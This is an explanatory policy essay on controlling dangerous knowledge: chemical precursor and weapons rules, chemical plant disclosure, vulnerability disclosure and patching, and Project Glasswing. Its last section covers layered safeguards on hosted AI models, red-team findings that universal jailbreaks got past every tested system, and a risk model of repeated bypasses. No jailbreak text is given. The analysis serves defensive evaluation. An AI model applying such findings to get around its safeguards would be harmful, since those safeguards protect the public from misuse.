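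Criminal networks in the drug trade increasingly get around the EU's list of controlled chemicals by substituting "designer precursors", which have no known legitimate use outside research and innovation, according to the European Commission's *commission cracks down chemical supply behind illegal drugs production*. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025) summarises the new rules that the Commission proposed in December 2025. EU governments have agreed to effectively ban designer precursors, with narrow exceptions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Council backs targeting drug precursors in sweeping crackdown*.

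This kind of substitution helps the regulator in one respect, because banning a chemical that industry doesn't need burdens almost nobody, whereas the chemicals criminals used before had thousands of honest buyers. But the regulator has to keep up with each new substitute. Two parliamentary committees therefore want companies to report suspicious purchases of chemicals that aren't yet listed, and want countries to be able to restrict an emerging chemical temporarily while the EU decides, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade*.

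### A treaty that bans a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, deals with the same problem on a larger scale. It defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose, because the chemical industry depends on many dangerous chemicals and the negotiators knew that any list would go out of date. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, counts as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and the type and amount are consistent with that purpose.

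Inspectors can't see a chemical's purpose, however, so the convention relies on lists, called schedules, for verification. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have a history as weapons, or closely resemble those that do, and have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

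The less industry needs a chemical, the stricter the rules. States may make Schedule 1 chemicals only in small amounts and at a few sites, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects. A state must declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, but the OPCW can routinely inspect the site only if output exceeds 200 tonnes. Similar rules cover many other plants that make organic chemicals, but not those that make only hydrocarbons or explosives.

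Even sites that qualify are rarely inspected. In a normal year the OPCW carries out about 240 industry inspections, and there are roughly 5,000 sites it could visit, so the average site would be inspected about once every twenty years. Riskier sites are inspected more often. For the two least strictly controlled categories, the convention also caps inspections in any one country at 20 a year, and inspectors give five days' notice.

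The negotiators chose to leave these gaps because companies feared for their trade secrets, states had to pay for the inspectors, and an army that wanted to fight with chemical weapons would need far more than a small workshop could make. A 30-tonne threshold is sensible for detecting cheating on that scale, but it offers no protection against a small group. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, before the convention took effect, and a similar group today would not declare its activities. The convention depends on member states to pass and enforce their own criminal laws against such groups.

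Any member that suspects a particular site can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Blocking it would take a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council. By the end of 2025, no state had asked for one. Governments may fear retaliation, or fear that an inspection would find nothing and clear a guilty state. Challenge inspections were the convention's main remedy for the gaps in routine inspection, so it is a serious weakness that no state has used them.

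### The convention's record

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. That completed the destruction of every stockpile declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which together held more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

Governments have nevertheless used chemical weapons several times since 1997. Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and chlorine in several other attacks. In 2017 the half-brother of North Korea's leader died after two women smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. North Korea has never joined the convention. In 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok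 nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. A woman later died after her partner found the discarded container and gave it to her. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The OPCW had certified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile in 2017.

Two of these cases show why the ban needed to be wider than the lists. Chlorine is on no schedule because water companies everywhere use it, and the Novichok agents were added to Schedule 1 only after the Salisbury attack. Both were illegal as weapons from the start because the ban also covers chemicals by their intended purpose. This made it possible to condemn the attackers, but it gave inspectors no routine way to find the weapons beforehand.

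The record is of limited use for judging the declaration thresholds. No public evidence suggests that Syria relied on a civilian factory making just under 30 tonnes a year. It hid part of a military programme and lied in its declaration. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the programme, several times the number he had declared. More visits to ordinary factories would probably not have revealed what Syria hid. Enforcement was also weak. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the body that had blamed Syria for the sarin attack, and the convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

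### Who may know what a chemical plant could do

Secrecy is sometimes still needed even when materials are controlled. In the 1990s the United States had to decide whether to publish chemical plant information that could help both people living nearby and anyone planning to attack the plants.

A gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, many of whom did not know what the plant contained. In 1990 Congress required American plants to write risk management plans. Each plan had to include a worst-case scenario, with estimates of how far escaping gas could travel and how many people lived within that distance. About 15,000 sites had to file plans by June 1999, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) intended to publish them online.

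The FBI and the chemical industry objected to publishing the scenarios. People living near a plant could use its plan to learn about that plant, but a searchable national database of plans would let somebody rank every plant by the number of people an attack might kill. The EPA agreed to leave the scenarios off its website, but anyone could still request the whole set under freedom-of-information law and post it.

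Congress closed that route in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted the scenarios from freedom-of-information requests for a year and ordered studies of the risks and benefits of disclosure. The Justice Department concluded that posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of an attack. The EPA concluded that disclosure would probably make accidents rarer and less severe. Its best evidence was indirect and came from the routine toxic emissions that factories had been required to publish since the late 1980s. Reported emissions had fallen by more than 40% in about a decade, partly because companies disliked being listed among the largest emitters.

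The government then opened at least 50 reading rooms around the country. A visitor who shows identification can read the scenarios for up to ten sites a month anywhere in the country, plus those for sites that could affect the area where they live or work. Visitors may take notes but not make copies. At ten sites a month, one person would need 125 years to cover 15,000 sites. The limit mainly makes it hard to compare targets, and does little to stop someone who has already chosen one.

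This is a clever compromise, but the burden falls mostly on residents. An attacker can spot a big chemical plant from the road and guess that a crowded neighbourhood beside it is in danger. A resident who has never wondered about the plant has to learn that the reading room exists, travel there during office hours and show identification to a federal official. Disclosure makes companies safer largely by embarrassing them, so it has little effect when hardly anyone reads the documents.

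In 2013, an explosion at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders, wrecked a nursing home and damaged schools nearby. The company had filed a risk management plan, but the plan covered only ammonia gas. The ammonium nitrate that exploded was not on the EPA's list, and a resident who read the plan in a reading room would not have learned about the danger it posed.

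Policy has moved back and forth since then. After the attacks of September 2001, the EPA took even the less sensitive parts of the plans off its website. In 2024 it put many of them back in a public search tool, without the worst-case scenarios. It also required companies to give safety information to anyone living within six miles who asked for it. In 2025, under a new administration, it took the tool down and said it would reconsider the rule. The reading rooms remained the main way for the public to see the worst-case scenarios.

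### The programme that lapsed

Secrecy about targets matters less if the targets are well guarded. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which required sites with significant amounts of any of about 300 chemicals to report what they held. The department then decided which sites were high-risk, about 3,200 by the end of the programme, and each of these had to write a security plan suited to its level of risk and submit to inspections. The department also checked people with access against a terrorist watchlist. Like the European rules, the programme relied on companies to report, and the fertiliser store in West had never done so.

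Congress had created the programme with an expiry date and renewed it several times. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it again. In the Senate, Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a quick vote, arguing that nobody had properly examined whether it worked or duplicated other rules. The programme expired on 28 July, and by the end of 2025 Congress had not revived it.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, could no longer require security plans, inspect sites or check names, though it still offers advice and voluntary visits. It said it had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month and that more than a third found at least one security gap. A year after the lapse, it estimated that some 200 sites had probably acquired enough dangerous chemicals to count as high-risk without the government's knowledge. The agency wanted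 its programme back, and its figures don't measure how many attacks the programme prevented. Paul's question deserved an answer, but a review would have been a better way to get one than letting the programme expire.

No terrorist is known to have exploited the lapse, but this is weak evidence that it is harmless, because attacks on American chemical plants were extremely rare before it too. The companies may also have kept the fences, cameras and guards they had already paid for. Security is more likely to decline gradually as equipment breaks and new managers look for savings, and federal inspectors no longer check for such problems.

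## How cybersecurity accepts, discloses and repairs weaknesses

Before a US federal agency may use a computer system, a senior official must decide whether its residual risk is acceptable. The rules are in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies. By contrast, no official had to sign for the extra risk when America's chemical security programme lapsed.

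### Signing for the risk

Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the authorising official receives an executive summary, a plan of the system's security and privacy controls, an assessor's report on those controls, and a "plan of action and milestones". This last document lists the known weaknesses and the dates by which the agency intends to fix them.

Suppose a payroll server runs on software that its maker no longer repairs, and a replacement is nine months away. The official who authorises the server can either refuse to let it run or accept the weakness for nine months by signing an authorisation to operate, on condition that staff disconnect the server from the internet. The official is accountable for that decision and can't delegate it.

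Authorisations traditionally lasted up to three years. If an agency monitors a system continuously, the official can grant an ongoing authorisation, which has scheduled reviews instead of an expiry date, as Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* explains. A major change to the system, a breach, a serious new threat or a new authorising official can trigger an earlier review. Unlike the British limits on individual risk, the framework sets no maximum that applies to everyone, and each agency decides how much risk it will tolerate.

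The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the government's personnel files, treated this process as paperwork. In November 2014 its inspector general reported that 11 of its major systems were running without a valid authorisation and recommended that it consider shutting them down, but OPM kept them running. The next spring it discovered that intruders had been copying its records, including background-check data on 21.5 million people. In April 2015 its chief information officer extended all the overdue authorisations, along with any due to expire by the end of September 2016. The inspector general warned that as many as 23 systems could go without a thorough security assessment.

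A valid authorisation would not have kept the intruders out, since they logged in with a contractor's stolen credentials. But the auditors had reported that none of OPM's major systems required staff to log in with an identity card, which is the sort of weakness an authorising official is supposed to weigh. The blanket extension meant accepting the risk without new evidence about it. It is hard to see what an authorisation can achieve beyond that when the agency can't function without the system and nobody is prepared to switch it off.

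### Which flaws to repair first

Most weaknesses never reach a senior official. Researchers and software makers publish flaws much faster than organisations can repair them, so technical staff must constantly decide which ones to leave unrepaired. Each published flaw gets a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register, and by mid-November 2026 the year's total had reached 100,000. The security company VulnCheck knew of real attacks on 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

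The share of this year's flaws known to have been exploited will rise, because attackers have had only months to use them and defenders don't notice every attack. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues found in *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020) that attackers had exploited about 5.5% of some 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018. A team that repaired flaws at random would still spend most of its time on ones that nobody was going to use.

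The usual severity score, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage an attack could do, but it doesn't predict whether anyone will attack. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates that chance. Its first version, described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019), covered the year after a flaw's publication. The version in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) covers only the next 30 days. Its developers trained a machine-learning model on 6.4 million observed exploitation attempts to learn which features tend to go with attacks. These include the product's vendor, the flaw's age, keywords in its description, mentions online and whether anybody has published working attack code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). The model recalculates every score daily.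 If the model is well calibrated, attackers will exploit, within the next month, about ten of every hundred flaws that score 0.1.

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) describes two measures of how well a rule chooses which flaws to repair. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. FIRST, the association of incident response teams that runs EPSS, compared two rules using attacks recorded in October 2023 on about 139,000 flaws.

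| Rule | Share of all flaws to repair | Coverage | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair everything with a severity score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| Repair everything with an EPSS score of 0.1 or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

The EPSS rule takes about a twentieth of the work, but it misses 37% of the flaws that attackers used. FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or the model, so outsiders can't fully check the scores. The model is also trained on detected attacks, so it is a poor guide to espionage that leaves no trace, such as a break-in at a single ministry. Attackers can read the scores too, and could favour flaws that defenders are likely to ignore. Daily updates limit this, because a flaw's score should rise once attacks on it are detected.

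### The catalogue of known exploited flaws

In 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also ran the chemical programme, started a catalogue of flaws that attackers were already using. It ordered federal agencies to repair each flaw by a deadline, typically two weeks for recent ones. It did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek.

Listed flaws get repaired sooner. In 2023 CISA reported that federal agencies fixed them nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems connected to the internet. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, estimated in 2024 that unlisted flaws took about three and a half times as long to repair. These comparisons probably overstate the catalogue's effect, since a flaw that criminals are using gets urgent attention anyway. Bitsight also found that federal agencies,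 which are required to meet the deadlines, met them more often than other organisations. This is somewhat better evidence that the deadlines themselves matter.

Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full repair rose to 43 days. These figures come from the telecommunications company Verizon. Officials quoted them when announcing new deadlines in June 2026, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

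Under the new order, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), agencies ask four questions about a flaw:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

When a flaw rates worst on all four criteria, the agency has three days to repair it. The agency must also look for intruders, since a patch does not remove anyone who is already inside. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) says that meeting three of the criteria is enough for the three-day deadline. An agency that can't repair a flaw in time may disable the software or take it off the internet, according to Satter's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (2026).

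CISA tested the new rules on the flaws at one agency. About 1% needed repair within three days, and more than 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. The new rules accept residual risk more openly than the old ones did, and they direct scarce staff to where they are most useful. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline. Agencies have until December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so there are no results yet.

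### A deadline for publishing

Someone who finds a new software flaw has dangerous knowledge, because it can help intruders as well as the vendor, and has to decide whom to tell. Some researchers used to publish everything immediately, while others told only the vendor, which might then do nothing for years.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately, sets a deadline, and publishes the details when the deadline arrives. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014. If attackers are already using a flaw, the team publishes after seven days. It has made only five exceptions in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

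The main argument for publishing a flaw is that a vendor has little reason to spend money fixing one its customers don't know about. Those customers also can't protect themselves, while some attackers may have known about the flaw for months. But publication also reveals the flaw to attackers who hadn't found it, and many customers take weeks to install a patch.

There is decent evidence that publication speeds up repair. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also became faster under Project Zero's deadline, taking an average of about 80 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2018 and 52 days in 2021. Part of that could be general improvement, or vendors prioritizing Project Zero's reports.

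Publication also increases attacks. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. They found 18, and the attacks had gone on for an average of ten months before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000, so secrecy had protected most people fairly well, though it had not protected the original targets.

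Vendors can't avoid this problem by releasing a patch without announcing it. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, measured attacks on decoy computers and found that patching a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, presumably because attackers compared the old and new software to see what had changed.

The best length for the deadline depends on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 secret flaws and the methods for exploiting them, and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of such flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw during a 90-day wait is about 1.4%, so giving the vendor three months adds little risk.

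Publishing the details of a software flaw is defensible because the vendor can usually fix it, after which the details are useful only against people who haven't updated. A 90-day deadline before publishing a recipe for a pathogen would make no sense unless somebody could vaccinate the population in that time.

### Why break-in tools are on open sale

Security teams also sell and share tools that attack known flaws. Metasploit, a free collection of working attacks, has been available since 2003. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from 2012, imitates an intruder trying to move through a network. Companies hire testers to use such tools on their systems, since trying an attack is the quickest way to learn whether the defences work. Open tools also let defenders study attacks and write software to recognise them.

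Criminals also use penetration-testing tools such as Cobalt Strike, often in pirated copies. In 2023 Microsoft and Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, won a court order that let them take down servers running pirated versions. Two years later, Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80%. That is the company's own figure, and some criminals have switched to other tools. Still, going after pirated copies burdens legitimate testers much less than a ban would.

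Governments made a cruder attempt in 2013. Companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team were selling spyware to repressive states, and the 41 countries that coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to restrict it. They controlled products that create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", and technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself.

But a good vulnerability report often contains that kind of knowledge. A researcher who sent one to a vendor in another country might have needed an export licence, and so might a company that discussed an attack with its own foreign staff. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because of the legal uncertainty. The US Commerce Department proposed rules that May but soon withdrew them after receiving more than 260 comments, nearly all of them hostile.

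The members narrowed the text in December 2017. They exempted knowledge that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack, and limited the software controls mainly to products that command and control intrusion software. American rules based on the new text took effect in March 2022, with an exception for most buyers in most countries.

The original Wassenaar controls restricted defenders but did rather little about the companies they were aimed at. Italy, a Wassenaar member, gave Hacking Team a general export licence in 2015 and revoked it only the next year. Even with a better definition of what is controlled, an export control on spyware works only if the exporting government wants to refuse the sale.

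### Project Glasswing

The balance between finding and fixing software flaws shifted sharply in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting such flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let the makers of important software repair their products before attackers had similar models. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it thought nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

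According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws in these projects. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those the model had rated serious. They judged 91% to be real and 62% to be real and serious.

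Repair was much slower. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. In October, Anthropic claimed that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check that number, and Bruce Schneier had already complained about the lack of detail (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

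The harshest assessment comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that by November, Anthropic's public ledger covered 37,966 findings in open-source software and marked only 217 as fixed. In two months, it had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

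These figures exaggerate the failure. VulnCheck itself counted 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marked as fixed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings when the ledger listed 202. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer by then, because people had to check them first, so much of the delay came before maintainers could start work on a fix.

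Garrity's claim about the quality of the reports has better support. Among flaws that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic has since begun sending some results straight to projects that volunteer to receive them. Maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Checking mistaken reports takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs.

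Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws, or 0.45%. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. That might be right, but vendors had patched many of them before publication, and a successful programme would also produce a low number.

Repair kept up much better where one organisation could find a flaw, write the patch and install it. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft shipped nearly 1,100 fixes in November, up from about 100 a month in 2025. A volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings can't increase their output that much.

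### Less time to repair

A patch protects only the people who install it, and they now seem to have less time to do so. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites a security vendor's figures in which the median time from disclosure to first exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to less than two. The drop is probably real but exaggerated, because a 2026 flaw that attackers first use in 2028 isn't in the figures yet, while the 2018 figure includes many such late attacks. Google's security company Mandiant reported that the average gap between a patch and an attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, so the trend began before AI models were much use for exploiting flaws.

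AI models may now be removing the few days defenders had left to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one group of attackers whose AI agent turns a new patch into a working attack without human help. Defenders can respond by patching faster, but that would not have helped against the suspected spies who, according to the same roundup, exploited a flaw in VMware's vCenter software for more than two months before a patch existed.

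Patching in a hurry has its own risks. After outages hit banks, airlines and offices in November 2026, security experts and American officials blamed rushed patches, which companies often install within hours and without full testing, but the evidence is mixed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, saw no sign that the outages were connected. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported the following week that Microsoft had traced its own outage to a fix that had run without trouble since July.

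The people who find flaws are also giving vendors less time to fix them. Since 2021, Project Zero had let vendors that met its 90-day deadline keep the details private for another 30 days while customers installed the patch. It dropped this extension in November 2026, so it now publishes at 90 days whether or not a patch exists. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced plans to cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027, with more time for some that are especially hard to fix.

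Both organisations argue that a flaw no longer stays secret for long, because a second model can find what the first one found. Neither gives a rate of rediscovery, but OpenSSH's developers have seen several cases, and the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, though late record-keeping may explain some of the increase.

If the annual chance of rediscovery were a hypothetical 50% instead of 5.7%, somebody else would find a given flaw about 16% of the time during a 90-day wait and about 5.5% of the time during a 30-day wait. The shorter deadline would prevent early rediscovery of about one flaw in ten. But when a vendor misses the deadline, every attacker learns about a flaw that still works. If vendors always use all the time they have, and a rediscovery does as much harm as publication, the shorter deadline would do more harm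 than good if more than about 11% of vendors that could meet 90 days failed to meet 30. The real break-even point is probably lower, because many rediscoveries are by honest researchers.

Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages because vendors said that some of them might give up on an impossible one, and that they would fix the flaws it reported ahead of worse ones reported by other people. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins fears that maintainers will "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. AI models can also write patches, but The Hacker News cites tests in which AI-written code introduced new flaws, so somebody still has to review it.

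Repair can still be useful when the backlog is growing. A patch achieves almost nothing if software contains a practically endless supply of flaws and attackers find different ones from defenders. But if everyone's models keep finding the same flaws, each patch removes one that an attacker would soon have found. The rise in duplicate findings therefore weakens the case for secrecy and strengthens the case for repair, at least for products whose makers can ship patches quickly and whose users install them.

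Much equipment is unlikely to be patched. In October 2026, attackers forced refrigeration systems in about 700 French supermarkets to defrost. VulnCheck later published 14 flaws in one of the affected brands of controller, each of which gave an intruder complete control. The controller also had a built-in master password. A supermarket is unlikely to employ anyone to patch its refrigeration controllers, but it could keep them off the public internet. This would block remote attacks on both the 14 published flaws and any that nobody has found yet.

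## What safeguards on hosted AI models leave over

When the developer of a hosted AI model repairs a safeguard, the change reaches every user at once, whereas the maker of a refrigeration controller can publish a patch but can't make a supermarket install it. This advantage helps only if the developer notices the misuse and the misuse takes long enough for somebody to react.

### The layers

Developers combine several safeguards because each one stops different people. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) discusses nearly all of the following.

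| Layer | How it works | Whom it mainly stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | People who ask directly |
| Filters | Separate AI models, called classifiers, check each request and answer and block the harmful ones | People whose wording gets past the refusal training |
| Monitoring | Software and staff look for suspicious patterns across many conversations | People whose requests look innocent one at a time |
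| Bans | The developer closes accounts and reports the worst cases to the police | People who need the model's help for a long time |
| Identity checks | Users have to prove who they are | Banned users who try to return, and people afraid of being traced |
| Repair | The developer looks for working bypasses and retrains the model and filters against them | People who rely on a bypass that somebody else found |
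| Restricted access | Only approved users get the most dangerous functions | People who can't pass the vetting |

The hypothetical developer in the safety case retrains its model and filters every 24 hours. It pays people who report bypasses, and it buys bypasses on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. Anthropic lists similar layers for its own models and adds security for the model parameters, since a thief who copied them could run the model without filters or bans.

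The layers are not fully independent, because filters are AI models too and a disguise that fools the main model may also fool them.

### How long an expert needs

The best public evidence on the strength of safeguards comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since late 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the institute's experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. They have found one in every system they tested, and the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

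Safeguards on at least some models have become harder to bypass. The Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required the expert to develop a new method. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

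This comparison covers only two models, in one of the best-defended fields. Simple methods that anyone could find still bypassed the safeguards on some other recent models, and safeguards that held up against biological requests were often much easier to bypass on other subjects. This is partly because developers can block a request more freely when it has few legitimate uses. For the same reason, chemical regulators are strictest about chemicals that industry doesn't need.

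Safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable. In a public competition to attack AI systems, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well the systems resisted. The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort and money a company puts into its defences, so weak safeguards on a leading model are largely the company's choice.

Later results are similarly uneven. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version.

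In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) differed more than a hundredfold between models, with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the cheapest to exploit. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak with an estimated cost below $14,000. This is a strong result, but an amateur with savings could afford to spend more.

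### From hours to harm

How much a seven-hour delay matters depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Clymer and colleagues offer a way to judge this. Their safety case covers novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt if a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one route. Safeguards reduce the risk by using up time, so more people give up before they succeed.

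The model needs these quantities:

- a, the expected number of attempts in a year
- D, the expected harm per successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that people spend on an attempt
- p_none(t), p_unguarded(t) and p_guarded(t), the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no AI model, with a model that has no safeguards, and with the safeguarded model
- Q, the number of harmful requests a person makes per hour with an unguarded model
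- E(r), the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests

The expected harm in a year, R, is the number of attempts multiplied by the harm per success and by the average chance of success. The integral takes that average over the different amounts of time people spend:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_guarded = a × D × ∫ p_guarded(t) f(t) dt

The uplift, U, is the harm that the safeguarded model adds:

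U = R_guarded − R_none

A final equation brings in the strength of the safeguards:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

With an unguarded model, a person needs r/Q hours to make r requests. Safeguards add E(r) hours, so the person reaches the same chance of success later.

The equation for R_none in the 2025 paper uses the success curve for the unguarded model instead of p_none. This must be a misprint, because the text defines R_none as the risk with no AI model. The printed equation would also make the uplift zero or negative however weak the safeguards were, since a safeguarded model never helps more than an unguarded one.

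Specialists in the type of attack estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none, and use tests of the model's capabilities to estimate p_unguarded and Q. To measure E(r), the developer hires a red team to try to defeat the safeguards. The team works through harmful requests written by the specialists, and the developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an unguarded model's answer. Red team members earn more when they succeed and own no shares in the company, so they have no reason to hold back.

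Because real bans would keep interrupting this test, the developer instead tells red team members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

### A bypass that lasts and one that doesn't

Suppose a harmful project takes 500 hours with an unguarded model, and the person needs the model's help on 60 different days. Both numbers are invented. Suppose also that getting past the safeguards takes seven hours, as it did in the Institute's test. If one bypass works for the whole project, the safeguards add seven hours, or 1.4%. If the developer blocks each bypass within a day, the person has to find 60 of them, which adds 420 hours, or 84%.

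To see how this affects the risk, suppose also that 100 people a year start such a project, half of those remaining give up during each 200 hours of work, and anyone who finishes has a 1% chance of causing the harm. Without AI, the project takes 1,000 hours.

| | Hours needed | People who finish, out of 100 | Expected successes a year | Successes added by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
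| No AI model | 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Model without safeguards | 500 | 17.7 | 0.177 | 0.146 |
| One bypass works throughout | 507 | 17.3 | 0.173 | 0.141 |
| New bypass needed on each of 60 days | 920 | 4.1 | 0.041 | 0.010 |

If the bypass keeps working, about 97% of the added risk remains, whereas daily repair removes 93% of it. Repair and bans can therefore matter much more than the first refusal for a long project. Most published tests measure how long it takes to find the first bypass and provide little information about how quickly the developer would notice and close it.

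Patching also limits the damage when somebody shares a bypass. A novice who copies one from a website spends minutes instead of seven hours, but the bypass works only until the developer patches it.

The result depends heavily on how patient people are. If half of those still trying gave up after every 2,000 hours of work, and the project took 5,000 hours without AI, daily repair would remove only about 17% of the added risk. Nobody has good data on how long would-be mass murderers persist. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that a developer who is too cautious everywhere will keep raising false alarms.

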